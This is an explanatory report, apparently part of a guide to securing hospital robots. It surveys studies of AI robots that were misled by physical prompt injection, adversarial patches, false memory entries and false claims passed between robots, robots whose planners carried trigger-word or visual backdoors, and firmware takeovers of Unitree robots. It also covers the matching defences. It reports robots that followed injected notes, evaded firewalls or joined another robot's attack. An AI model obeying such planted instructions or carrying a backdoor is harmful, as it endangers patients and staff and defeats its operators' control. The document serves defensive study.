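Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, can detect a trolley that the camera missed, but it can't show who put up a poster. Neither lidar nor a rule about posters helps if the robot has stored a wrong room number and never checks it.

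### Patterns that mislead the camera

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that an attacker has optimized to change a model's output when the pattern appears in the camera's view. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports a test on a real arm controlled by OpenVLA. The patch was 18 cm square and faced the camera from a rigid stand. It cut the arm's success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another. In simulation, compressing or blurring the images did not suppress the attack. The attack would probably work less often on a robot driving down a corridor, because the robot would view the patch from changing angles and distances.

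Staff can't rely on spotting a malicious patch, because it can look like an ordinary picture. With full access to the model, the attack in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) made every simulated task fail, compared with failure rates of 39.5% with a harmless patch and 23.5% with no patch. The printed patch also drove a real robot arm to a position the attacker had chosen and held it there. The arm resumed work when the researchers removed the patch and stopped again when they put it back. Ma and colleagues add that an attack placed in the robot's surroundings can keep working after a software update.

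### What randomised smoothing guarantees

Randomised smoothing is a way to prove that small changes to an image can't alter a classifier's answer. Software makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has a probability of at least p, where p is above one half. Then no change to the image smaller than R can alter the answer, where

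R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

R is called the certified radius. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

The formula comes from the worst case, a flat boundary between the winning label and the others. If a share p of the noisy copies falls on the winning label's side, the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) away from the original image. An attacker who shifts the image that far toward the boundary leaves only half the copies with the winning label. No other shape of boundary lets a smaller shift succeed.

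For example, let pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), with σ = 0.25. If the classifier labels at least 90% of the noisy copies "trolley", then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.32.

A patch 50 pixels square covers 7,500 values in a colour image. If it changes each by 0.5, the total change is 0.5 × √7,500, or about 43, which is 135 times the certified radius. Covering this patch with the same p would require a σ of about 34, and noise that strong would obscure the image. Other certificates are designed for patches, but they assume a maximum patch size, and an attacker can print a larger one.

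The certificate also covers only one answer about one image. Liu and colleagues argue that a robot's risk depends on its whole trajectory, where small errors can build up. An error of one millimetre per movement, always in the same direction, puts a gripper 20 cm off after 200 movements if nothing corrects it.

Computing a new certificate for every image doesn't solve this. Software estimates p from a random sample, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. If that chance is one in a thousand and the camera takes 600 images during a delivery, the chance of at least one wrong certificate could be about 45%. Running a large model on hundreds of noisy copies of every image would also be slow.

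### Comparing one sensor with another

Sensors in a robot arm's joints measure their angles, so software can calculate the arm's position without a camera. The camera image should show the arm in the same position. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) compares the two positions to detect patches, which tend to disturb the arm's apparent position. In the test, a real arm running OpenVLA had to put a toy duck in a bowl.

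| Condition | Successful runs out of 20 |
|---|---|
| No patch | 19 |
| Patch, no defence | 5 |
| Patch, with defence | 16 |

The defence detected the patch in all 20 attacked runs. The researchers used an existing patch attack. Someone who knew about the check could try to design a patch that leaves the arm's apparent position unchanged. The check might also miss a patch that hides only a trolley, because joint sensors don't detect trolleys.

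A hospital could check the robot's camera-based obstacle detection against lidar. If the vision software detects no obstacle in a corridor but the lidar measures something 1.2 metres ahead, the robot should slow down, act on the shorter distance and look again. Small differences are normal, so an engineer has to set a tolerance. If it is too tight, the robot will stop constantly, and if it is too loose, an attacker can introduce errors that stay within it.

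Comparing sensor readings works only if the sensors fail for different reasons. A camera and a lidar can both miss a clean glass door, so the robot also needs ultrasonic or contact sensors. An attacker might mislead the lidar with an object's shape and the camera with its surface.

An intruder on the robot's internal network may be able to falsify several sensors at once. In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) sent false lidar messages to a simulated robot running ROS 2 with its security features off. Software turned the readings into a text description of eight directions and added it to the language model's standing instructions. The robot turned or stopped as the attacker intended in all 90 trials. In 30 of them, the robot stopped even though the description listed the way ahead as clear and the other seven directions as blocked.

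An intruder with this access could command the motors directly, but Dorzhiev points out that false readings are harder to detect, because in the logs the robot appears to be responding sensibly to obstacles. Comparing the lidar with the camera would not help much if the intruder could also send false camera messages. Authenticating messages would block this intruder but not an adversarial patch, because the misleading image comes from the genuine camera.

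### Signs that the robot reads correctly

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, built a program that searches for the wording and appearance of a sign most likely to change a model's decision. They optimized each sign over many images so it could work in scenes the program had not used. They then printed signs and tested them on a small robotic vehicle with another vehicle blocking its path, so the correct decision was to stop. The table shows the share of photographs for which the model ordered the vehicle to proceed.

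| Model | No sign | Sign on the vehicle ahead | Sign beside the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.28% | 87.76% | 92.50% |
| InternVL | 17.40% | 54.29% | 42.14% |

These figures measure the models' decisions rather than actual collisions, and both models are old. GPT-4o's explanations show that poor vision was not the problem. One explanation included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but still concluded from the sign that it was safe to proceed.

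The researchers also tested a simulated drone that had to choose between a clear roof and one covered in debris. Without a sign, it always landed on the clear roof, but a sign diverted it to the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked on a driving model, so people nearby might not understand a sign that misdirects a robot.

A lidar and a safety filter could have stopped the vehicle because the obstacle was physically there, but they do not protect against a sign that only changes the destination.

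### Masking, verification and a firewall

In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) tested three defences on a sorting task. A model received a photograph of fruit, vegetables and coloured baskets, and had to put a fruit in the blue basket. To attack the model, the researchers placed one of 20 printed notes on the table. They used three arrangements of the objects and three wordings of the command, and ran 1,800 attacked trials per model.

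Notes that only labelled a place, such as a collection point, never worked. Notes written as if they came from an operator or a safety system worked in 57–80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, depending on the command. Spelling out the sorting rule in the command made both models more vulnerable overall, apparently because the note could then replace that rule.

The defences were:

- **Warning:** the prompt tells the model to ignore instructions in the scene.
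- **Two-stage verification:** after the model writes a plan, a separate call to the same model compares the plan with the command and corrects it if necessary.
- **Text masking:** software finds text in the photograph and covers it with a solid colour before the model receives the image.

The table shows the share of trials in which the model chose the item and basket that the attacker wanted.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL |
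|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Warning | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Two-stage verification | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Text masking | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Samarakoon and colleagues report that benign task success stayed at baseline with each defence, but give no percentages. They tested this with a harmless note on the table and a task that didn't require reading, so the result doesn't show how much masking would hinder a robot that has to check drug labels.

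Some attacks still succeeded after verification because the verifying model receives the same photograph, including the note. Giving it only the command and the plan would prevent this, but it could no longer check the plan against the scene. Masking the text in the photograph removes the cause if the software finds all of it, so an attacker would try to evade the text detector. The researchers used fixed notes and did not test such evasion.

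RIPA's firewall inspects text after the robot has read it from an object or transcribed it from speech. Fixed rules search for known attack patterns, pass text that looks clean, block some text outright, and send the rest to a second language model for a decision. Across five models, attacks succeeded in 83.5% of runs without the firewall, and the firewall stopped all the known patterns.

Dorzhiev then disguised the attacks in 19 ways and tried each 30 times. The robot followed the injected command in 58 of the 570 trials, or 10.2%. All 58 came from two disguises, which worked in 30 and 28 of their 30 trials. An attacker who found either one could get past the firewall almost every time. The second language model never examined these messages because the rules had classified them as clean, so in practice the firewall's protection depended on its list of patterns.

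The firewall blocked none of 20 harmless commands, but this is weak evidence that it rarely blocks legitimate ones. A firewall that wrongly blocked 14% of harmless commands would still have about a 5% chance of letting all 20 through. Each harmless command also mentioned only one destination. One of the firewall's rules blocks any message that mentions both of the robot's zones, so it would presumably reject a legitimate order to carry a box from one zone to the other. Dorzhiev does not report how many legitimate tasks the robot completed with and without the firewall.

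A hospital could avoid relying on detecting malicious wording by masking text in the planner's images and using separate software to read what the robot needs. A barcode scanner could identify the drug, and a classifier limited to the fixed list of signs described earlier could recognize detour signs.

### False entries in memory

A poster stops affecting the robot after the robot passes it, unless the robot stores what it read. Suppose a visitor falsely tells the robot that the pharmacy has moved to room 641. The robot summarizes the conversation and saves "Pharmacy: room 641". A week later, a nurse who has never met the visitor asks for a drug. The robot retrieves the entry and goes to the wrong room.

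An injection filter would miss this entry, just as it would miss a false stock record. The summary also omits that the information came from an unknown visitor. Liu and colleagues warn that automatic summaries, reflections on past tasks and saved skills can entrench a false entry. For example, if the robot saved a new route to room 641, deleting the original sentence would not remove the route.

Liu and colleagues propose attaching a source, a time, a level of authority and a permitted use to every piece of information. The visitor's claim might then look like this:

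| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Belief | The pharmacy is in room 641 |
| Source | Speech in the corridor, speaker unknown |
| Recorded | 3 March, 10:42 |
| Expires | 3 March, 18:00 |
| May affect | Nothing until pharmacy staff confirm it |

The record makes several protections possible:

- **Checks on writing.** The robot holds a new belief in quarantine until an authorized person or an independent source confirms it. It could store harmless details, such as how long a lift usually takes, without this step.
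- **Provenance on reading.** Before the planner uses an entry, ordinary software checks whether its source has the authority to affect the present decision. A visitor's remark could prompt the robot to ask a question, but not to change where it collects drugs.
- **Expiry.** Old entries stop counting unless someone confirms them again. If the robot makes 40 deliveries a day, an entry that lasts one day can affect at most 40 of them, while one that staff discover after a month could have affected 1,200.
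- **Rollback.** Staff can delete a false entry together with every summary, route and skill based on it, then check the deliveries that used it.

As with the labels in FIDES, a summary should have no more authority than its least trusted source. It should expire as soon as any source does. Otherwise, the robot could summarize an expired rumour and then treat it as a current fact. The robot also should not count its own repetition of a belief as confirmation.

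None of this detects false information entered through an account with the right authority, such as when an intruder uses a pharmacist's login. Expiry and rollback limit the damage, but they can't undo a dose that a patient has already received.

The case for these remedies comes mostly from reasoning and experience with other software. Liu and colleagues collected 61 defences, of which only two cover memory, retrieved documents or similar context. They call for tests of how long a false entry persists across tasks.

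### Claims from other robots

When one robot tells another that a corridor is clear, the second robot has information it hasn't checked. *When Coordination Becomes a Threat* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that a robot may refuse an unsafe request from a person but accept the same content when another robot sends it as a progress report. Adding safety rules to the robots' prompts helped them reject unsafe requests, but false claims could still spread once a robot had repeated them.

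One defence, the Claim Provenance and Verification Gate, checks each message for supporting evidence, such as a record of a local inspection. It passes verified claims unchanged and labels the others with a warning that they are not proof, for example, that an area is clear or that someone has given approval.

Huang and colleagues tested the gate with one model, Qwen3, in robot teams organized in three different ways. In each, the attacker was either an outsider who could talk to one robot or an insider who controlled one. The gate reduced the average violation rate from 70.0% to 36.6% and the number of unsafe actions triggered from 81 to 45. It helped least against an insider in a team that started from a central plan, where the rate fell only from 66.7% to 54.2%.

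This is a useful reduction, but the gate still lets unverified claims through with a warning, and the receiving model can act on them anyway. Software that prevented unverified claims from authorizing any action would be stronger, but it would cause more delays while robots waited for evidence. The tests used one task for each type of team and three runs per condition. Every run was under attack, so the tests don't show how the gate would affect honest coordination.

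A robot needs evidence for the claims other robots send it, preferably from its own sensors. A valid signature proves which robot sent a message, but the message can still be false if an attacker controls the sender or an outsider has deceived it.

Liu and colleagues suggest requiring several robots to confirm a fact independently. If at most f robots are compromised, any group of f + 1 robots that agree must include at least one uncompromised robot. With one compromised robot on a ward, two matching reports would be enough. But an uncompromised robot can still be wrong, and two robots with the same vision model may both miss a trolley because of the same adversarial patch.

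A simpler precaution is to keep one robot's input out of another robot's prompt. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) simulated two kitchen robots controlled by the same language model. Normally, a single call to the model chose actions for both robots. They inserted into one robot's observations a false notice that a mug and an egg were contaminated and that the robot should break them. They then ran this arrangement five times and compared it with five runs using separate calls, in which each robot's prompt contained only its own observations.

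| Result | Shared call | Separate calls |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the second robot joined the attack | 60% | 0% |
| Share of the attacker's goals completed | 90% | 50% |
| Runs in which the robots completed the whole legitimate task | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Separate calls stopped the notice from spreading but did not protect the robot that read it. When both robots received the notice, the second robot joined the attack in every run, whether or not the calls were separate.

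Isolating the prompts had closed one route between the robots, but they still shared a memory. Nagaraja and colleagues wrote a new false claim that breaking the egg would protect the food the second robot was carrying. The claim entered the shared memory in all five runs and appeared in the second robot's reasoning in four. In one run, the second robot broke the egg after finishing its own task. Checks on writing to the shared memory might have blocked the claim.

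Five runs are too few to estimate how often this would happen. Dorzhiev describes an attack that appeared to work every time in five runs but succeeded in only 61 of 100.

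## Securing the models, add-ons and software a robot is built from

The checks described so far are all software, so an intruder who can replace that software can remove them. In August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed a way to take full control of a Unitree G1 humanoid. An intruder with that control could switch off the robot's collision detection or plant a backdoor in its AI models (Paganini, 2026, *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*).

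A hospital therefore needs to verify the integrity of each component, meaning that the component now running is the one its maker approved and that it was sound when the maker approved it.

A digital signature can establish that a model, add-on or piece of software is the approved one. The maker computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs it with a private key. The robot checks the signature with a matching public key. A valid signature shows that the file hasn't changed since the maker signed it, but not that the file was safe at that point. If someone poisons a model during training and the maker then signs it, the robot will accept the signature.

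### How a backdoor survives normal tests

Routine tests can miss a backdoor because the attacker keeps the model's ordinary performance intact. Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this at Binghamton University in *MuTRAP*, a paper accepted for the 2026 IROS robotics conference.

They considered robots that share a language model on a central server. Each robot adapts the model to its own job with a soft prompt, a small set of learned numbers that goes in front of every request. MuTRAP leaves the shared model untouched and poisons only the soft prompt, so a signature on the shared model would reveal nothing. The attacker has to supply the training data or control the training, which minimizes

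error on normal requests + error on producing the harmful plan when a trigger word is present

The first term penalizes any damage to ordinary plans, which are exactly what routine tests measure.

Researchers planted two trigger words in each of seven models, and triggered requests then produced 97–100% of the harmful steps. Without a trigger, the models scored 99.4–100% on a measure where higher scores mean fewer of those steps. The 97–100% figure counts steps rather than whole plans, so a plan to find and pick up a knife scores two thirds even if the robot never cuts anyone. The researchers also ran a triggered plan on a real robot arm, with a toy knife and a toy hand.

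They compared five of the backdoored models with clean versions on six simulated household tasks. Averaged across the tasks, each backdoored model succeeded slightly more often than its clean version. This was probably chance, because the results varied so much between tasks, but a buyer who chose by test score would have picked the backdoored model every time.

Tests that add odd words to requests might do better. When the researchers planted ten triggers chosen by older methods, other odd words also set off the attack, in up to 71.6% of requests. MuTRAP's optimized triggers reduced this to 2.5%. Even at that rate, a tester who added random nonsense words to 100 requests would have about a 92% chance of seeing at least one harmful plan, if the trials were independent. An attacker could respond by training the model to ignore more nonsense words.

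The experiments used household tasks and fairly small open models, and did not test any defence. As a precaution against this attack, a hospital could train its own soft prompt on deliveries its staff have reviewed. An outsider would then have no opportunity to poison the prompt, though the shared model could still contain a backdoor.

### PROTEA: a second model checks each step

*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, presents a defence that checks the plan instead of the planner. Software first removes objects that the plan doesn't involve, then a second language model judges each action in turn. After each action that passes, the model updates a description of the surroundings. This lets it connect steps that are far apart, such as pouring bleach into a cup and serving coffee in that cup ten steps later, which may each look harmless alone.

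The researchers took 750 ordinary household plans and inserted harmful behaviours, sometimes scattered among five or more harmless steps. The table compares PROTEA with a simpler method that gives the judging model the whole plan at once. "Caught" is the share of malicious plans the judging model flagged, and "correct alarms" is the share of flagged plans that were malicious.

| Judging model | Whole plan: caught | Whole plan: correct alarms | PROTEA: caught | PROTEA: correct alarms |
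|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 94.0% | 90.2% | 92.4% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 96.3% | 85.6% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3 mini | 95.5% | 92.9% | 94.6% | 68.9% |

For these models, checking each step caught no more attacks than reading the whole plan, and it raised more false alarms. For example, the judges objected to a robot approaching a bin or throwing away clean towels. PROTEA's step-by-step checking helped weaker judges much more. Phi-4 and Mixtral caught only about half of the malicious plans when they read the whole plan, and substantially more when they checked each step.

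Altaweel and colleagues don't report how often harmless plans triggered alarms, and the figures above depend on the mix of plans. If half of the plans were malicious, Grok would have flagged about 43% of harmless plans with PROTEA and 7% without it. At those rates, a robot that makes 40 deliveries a day would trigger about 17 false alarms a day with PROTEA and three without it. Either number might lead staff to start ignoring the alarms.

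PROTEA also assumes that the judging model is trustworthy. This assumption is easier to defend because the judge never receives the user's request, so a trigger word in the request can't reach it. However, a trigger object in the room could reach it through the description of the surroundings. The researchers did not test PROTEA on plans from MuTRAP, or against an attacker who chose harms that the judge tends to miss. The judges most often missed the loss of important items, such as keys or a phone thrown in a bin. On a hospital ward, a robot might similarly throw away a patient's medicine.

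Like the logic-based plan checks described earlier, PROTEA can stop a harmful plan, but the backdoor stays in the planner.

### Inspecting or repairing the model

A vision-language-action model (VLA) may not produce a plan that a defender can check, so the defender has to look inside the model. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TrustVLA*, tested this approach on models with two published backdoors, BadVLA and INFUSE. In simulation, the backdoored models completed 93–99% of their tasks under normal conditions but none when a small visual trigger was in view. INFUSE can survive even if the buyer trains the model further on clean data.

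TrustVLA works in four steps:

1. The owner runs the robot on ordinary tasks. Software records how uncertainty varies across the image and through the model's layers, and uses these records to set a threshold for an abnormality score.
2. While the robot works, software calculates the score for each image. A trigger tends to make the model's uncertainty unusually uniform across the scene.
3. If the score exceeds the threshold, software looks for a small region, at most about 6% of the image, that attracts unusual attention in the model's later layers. It covers the region and recalculates the score.
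4. If the score returns to normal, software paints over that region to match its surroundings and gives the model the altered image. If no region passes, the robot enters a fail-safe mode.

The next table shows how much the trigger reduced the robot's normal success rate, averaged over four sets of simulated tasks. A value of 100% means the robot failed every task it would otherwise have completed.

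| Defence | BadVLA | INFUSE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Compressing the image | 100% | 100% |
| Adding noise to the image | 100% | 100% |
| ΔW Auditing, which resets part of the model | 99.9% | 60.1% |
| TrustVLA | 7.0% | 2.2% |

TrustVLA detected the trigger in 99.5% of BadVLA runs and all INFUSE runs, with no false alarms in 2,000 clean runs for each. On a real robot arm, the trigger cut successes to 1 out of 30 attempts on each of two tasks. TrustVLA raised them to 15 and 24, close to the 17 and 28 that the backdoored model achieved with no trigger in view. A clean model achieved 26 and 30, so a buyer who had one for comparison might have noticed that the backdoored model performed worse even without the trigger.

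The monitor may not stay free of false alarms in a ward, where people and equipment move constantly and the scene may soon differ from the calibration runs. Fu and colleagues make no claims about severe scene changes, triggers designed to evade the monitor, or word triggers like MuTRAP's. If the trigger were part of the saline bag, painting over it could hide the object the arm has to grasp. The owner also needs access to the model's internals, which a closed cloud model doesn't offer.

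TrustVLA hides the trigger each time it appears but leaves the backdoor in place, whereas repairing the model would remove the backdoor itself. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, found that a backdoor takes over a few of the directions in which fine-tuning changes a model's weights. Their method, OrthoPurify, finds these directions by briefly training the original model on a small clean dataset and comparing the resulting weight changes with those in the backdoored model. It then removes the hijacked directions in one step.

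OrthoPurify reduced attack success to near zero without slowing the model, but Yang and colleagues designed it for vision-language models, so it still needs testing on models that control robots. Another repair, ΔW Auditing, gives reason for caution because it removed some of INFUSE's effect and almost none of BadVLA's. An owner who doesn't know which backdoor a model contains can't easily confirm that a repair has worked.

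### Poisoned tool descriptions and malicious skills

A planner's prompt includes a tool description, a short text, usually from the tool's maker, that explains how to use the lift. Someone who controls that text can add an instruction, for example to include the patient's name in every call to the lift. The planner may follow the instruction even when it is using a different tool, because the description stays in the prompt.

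A poisoned tool description can get around the separation of instructions from data. CaMeL's planner reads tool descriptions before it writes its program, so a poisoned one could change the program's steps. A stock record cannot do this because the planner never reads it. CaMeL's policies could still block a forbidden call.

A software agent's skill combines instructions and scripts, so a malicious one can mislead the planner or do damage directly when the agent runs the scripts. The usual remedies cover different parts of the problem:

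| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Pinned version:** the robot loads only the exact file that the hospital approved, identified by its hash | A harmless add-on turning malicious in an update | The approved file may already be malicious, and its old flaws remain until staff approve a new version |
| **Signing:** the robot loads only files signed by a known publisher | A stranger's package posing as the real one | A dishonest or hacked publisher can sign anything |
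| **Review:** a person or program reads the instructions and scripts | Harmful content that is visible in the package | A script can fetch its harmful part later |
| **Isolation:** scripts run without access to other files, tools or the network | Damage beyond the skill's own job | The instructions can still mislead the planner |

A hospital can go further by writing its own tool descriptions. For the lift, "Sends the lift to a floor. Input: floor number" is enough. The only text from the tool's maker that then reaches the planner's prompt is what the tool returns, which the hospital can treat as untrusted data. Staff would have to rewrite the description whenever the tool changed, but a delivery robot has few tools.

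Ordinary programming errors in an add-on can be just as serious. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability catalogue of Spain's national cybersecurity agency, describes one in the G1. The robot's chatbot accepted uploaded "knowledge" files without properly checking where it saved them. An attacker on the same network could place a file among the scripts that the robot runs with full control. A filter on the chatbot's language would not have helped, because the attack didn't depend on how the chatbot processed language.

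### UniPwn

A new robot has no Wi-Fi password, so its owner sends one from a phone over Bluetooth. In September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed UniPwn, an attack on this setup process in Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids. It combined three weaknesses, as IEEE RAS explains:

- **Hard-coded keys.** The robots encrypted their setup messages with keys built into the firmware, the software stored on the device. Makris had already published the keys in July.
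- **Weak authentication.** A robot treated anyone who could encrypt one fixed word with those keys as an authorized user.
- **Command injection.** When the robot connected to Wi-Fi, it could run text in the network name or password as a command, with full control of the system.

The last weakness comes from the same mistake as SQL injection, pasting outside text into a command. The attack needed no cable or password, and a hijacked robot could find and take over others within Bluetooth range. One flaw affected four products because they share code. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) traces the firmware of all Unitree models to a single codebase.

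Makris and Finisterre had contacted Unitree in May, but the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon.

### UniBLEed, and whether the fix removed the cause

Eleven months after UniPwn, Laflamme published UniBLEed, which again gave an attacker full control of a G1 from Bluetooth range. It worked on the G1 EDU with firmware up to version 1.5.2.

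| Part of the setup process | UniPwn | UniBLEed |
|---|---|---|
| Secret key | Built into the firmware and already public | Obtainable from Unitree's cloud for any robot, with any free account |
| First contact | No real proof of ownership | No Bluetooth pairing |
| Wi-Fi password | Text could run as a command | Text could alter a configuration file and make the robot join the attacker's network |
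| Full control | Through the injected command | Through an overlong message that overwrote part of the robot's memory |

By 2026 an attacker could no longer take over a G1 with the published keys alone. But the robot still accepted Bluetooth messages from strangers, handled the Wi-Fi password unsafely, and gave its setup software full control of the system. Unitree had apparently fixed the route UniPwn used but not the conditions that made it dangerous. Laflamme then found another route through the same setup process.

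Two other reports fit this explanation. A photograph in Posch (2026), *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs*, shows commands running through the Wi-Fi password on a Unitree robot dog, though that robot may have had old firmware. In October, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) listed a new command injection flaw in the Go2, rated 9.4 out of 10 for severity. The flaw may be in a different part of the software, but it shows Unitree had not eliminated this kind of mistake.

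Fixing the cause would mean storing the network name and password only as values, never as part of a script. It would also mean running the setup software with permission to change only the Wi-Fi settings. An attacker who found another programming error could then disconnect the robot but not take control of its legs.

### Separate keys and authenticated pairing

If 1,000 robots share a key, an attacker who extracts it from one can unlock them all. With a separate key for each device, the same work unlocks one robot. A phone can then prove that it has the key without sending it. The robot sends a random number, and the phone replies with

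code = MAC(key, random number)

A message authentication code (MAC) is a short value that only someone with the key can calculate. The robot does the same calculation and compares the results. An eavesdropper can't reuse an old reply, because the robot chooses a new number each time.

Giving each robot a separate key doesn't help if the manufacturer's cloud will decrypt that key for strangers. On the G1, a nearby stranger could request an encrypted copy of the robot's key, and Unitree's cloud would decrypt it without checking who owned the robot. Qu, Xu and Xiao had also exploited a flaw in Unitree's cloud that let them take over any G1 connected to the internet, according to the Chaos Computer Club's programme for their talk.

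Authenticated pairing can avoid this dependence on the cloud. The robot could accept a new phone only after someone pressed a button behind a locked panel and typed in a code from the robot's screen. The phone and robot would then create a new key that the maker never holds. A person nearby could not get past this step by sending Bluetooth messages, provided the software that receives them has no memory errors. UniBLEed needed such an error to gain full control.

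### Secure boot and signed updates

Makris warned that an intruder could hide a malicious program in a robot's startup routine and stop the owner from installing new firmware. Secure boot protects against this by checking each layer of software before it runs:

chip → startup program → operating system → robot software and AI models

The chip contains the maker's public key and a small program that nobody can alter. That program checks the signature on the startup program, which checks the operating system, and so on. The robot refuses to load any layer that an intruder has changed. Many designs stop checking at the operating system, but a robot also needs to check its model files and safety settings, which Laflamme warned an intruder could tamper with.

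Secure boot doesn't stop the initial break-in. UniPwn and UniBLEed exploited flaws in Unitree's genuine firmware, which would have passed every signature check. An intruder could also retake control after each restart until Unitree fixed the flaws.

Updates that fix vulnerabilities also need signatures. Encryption is a poor substitute, because a robot must hold the key to decrypt an update, and anyone who extracts that key may be able to make a convincing fake. With a signature, the robot holds only the public key, which can check updates but can't sign them. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) reports that Unitree encrypted its updates but attackers could obtain the key material, so a robot might trust an altered update. In February 2026, this appeared to affect every current Unitree product, though there was no publicly documented way to insert a malicious update into the update process.

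The robot must also refuse old firmware versions. The maker's signatures on them are still valid, so an attacker could otherwise reinstall one with a known flaw. A counter in protected memory can prevent this by recording the lowest version the robot may accept.

### Messages inside the robot

The ROS 2 framework divides a robot's software into programs called nodes, which exchange messages on named topics. For example, the navigation node might publish a speed on one topic for the wheel controller to read. By default, any program that can reach the robot's internal network can also publish a speed, and the controller has no way to check who sent it.

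ROS 2 has an optional security layer that gives nodes certificates to prove their identity, signed permission files that list the topics they may use, and keys to authenticate and encrypt messages. A compromised camera node could then still send false images, but not wheel speeds. The layer removes the cause of one attack, in which an intruder on the network poses as the navigation software.

However, the layer only helps if someone switches it on and configures it well. Liu and colleagues cite research in which stolen keys and faulty configuration defeated it. A node needs its private key to work, so an intruder with full control of the robot's computer can usually read or use that key. And if the hospital narrows a node's permissions, the old signed file may remain valid until it expires.

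INCIBE describes two related weaknesses in the G1. The robot stored a secret key where any program on it could read it, and a bridge passed messages from the network into its internal messaging system, DDS, without authentication. ROS 2 normally uses DDS too. If a bridge like this had a valid certificate, the security layer would accept whatever it forwarded, including an attacker's commands. The bridge therefore has to authenticate the original sender and limit which commands it passes on.

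### The Shark vacuums

Each Shark robot vacuum had its own digital certificate for connecting to the company's cloud service, but a researcher known as tokay0 found that a certificate taken from one vacuum could be used to send commands to others in the same cloud region. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that tokay0 bought two vacuums and used one to take control of the other. On models with the right hardware, this exposed the live camera, the map of the home and the Wi-Fi password.

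The cloud service used certificates to authenticate each vacuum correctly, but it didn't restrict what the vacuum was authorized to do once connected. It should have allowed each vacuum to send and receive only messages addressed to that vacuum. Without this rule, every vacuum contained a credential that could be used to control other vacuums, and its owner could extract that credential at leisure.

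Over 24 hours, tokay0 saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers in one region. About 674,000 of those devices sent the kind of reply associated with the command feature. This suggests how many vacuums were exposed, but there is no public evidence that criminals attacked any of them. SharkNinja fixed the flaw in its cloud service by 20 July 2026, so owners didn't have to install anything.

A hospital that rents delivery robots faces the same risk if the maker serves many hospitals from one cloud. The hospital should ask the maker to demonstrate that one customer's robot can't send commands to another customer's robot.

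### What makers have fixed

Central fixes reach every customer at once, but a flaw in the robot itself lasts until its owner installs new firmware. UniBLEed needed both kinds of fix. Unitree added the missing ownership check to its cloud in July 2026, which stopped attackers from obtaining other people's keys. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that in late August owners could still recover their own robot's key and the Bluetooth flaws remained. A key stolen before July would presumably still work unless Unitree had replaced it.

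| Flaw | Status by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| UniPwn | Unitree announced in September 2025 that most fixes were complete |
| UniBLEed | Cloud flaw fixed. Firmware 1.5.5.0, released on 1 September, reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme had not checked it |
| Shark vacuums | Fixed in the cloud |
| Ghost Robotics Vision 60, a robot dog used by armed forces | No fix reported |

The Vision 60 had an administration page with no login, so anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could watch its cameras, steer it or trigger its emergency stop. Another flaw let an attacker on the network cut off the real operator and keep them from regaining control.

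On 2 December the Robotic Hacking Community, a group with ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public database of known flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I. summarizes the group's first analysis, which assessed 1,134 flaws. Attackers could exploit 897 of them (79.1%) over a network or from nearby, and only eight required touching the hardware. Among 255 flaws specific to robots, attackers could exploit 167 (65.5%) over a network with no login and no action by the user. The group judged that 81 could seriously affect physical safety.

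Only 127 of those 255 robot flaws, or 49.8%, had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% of the flaws in AI software. Some of the others may have undocumented fixes. A maker may also have few entries in the database because researchers have given its robots little scrutiny. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the robot security company Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are affordable and easy to obtain.

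For an owner who can't wait for a fix, Mayoral-Vilches recommends connecting the robot only to an isolated Wi-Fi network and disabling its Bluetooth. Both remove routes that an attacker needs, and neither requires detecting an attack. But owners of Unitree robots may find it difficult to disable Bluetooth. Mayoral-Vilches told the magazine that "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real."

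## How much confidence test results justify

Some robot defences have perfect test records. RuleGraph stopped all 70 harmful requests in tests by Taheri and colleagues, and RoboGuard stopped all 35 that its designers tried on a real wheeled robot. How far a hospital can rely on such results depends on what it wants to conclude from them.

"No attack succeeded in 35 trials" is a measured rate and describes only those trials. "The true rate is at most 8.2%, with 95% confidence" is a statistical bound that extends to future trials. It assumes that future attacks come from the same pool as the tested ones, and that the trials are independent, meaning that one result doesn't change the chances in the next. "No plan that breaks this formula can reach the motors" is a proof. It covers every possible plan, but it assumes that the formula and the software describe the real robot correctly.

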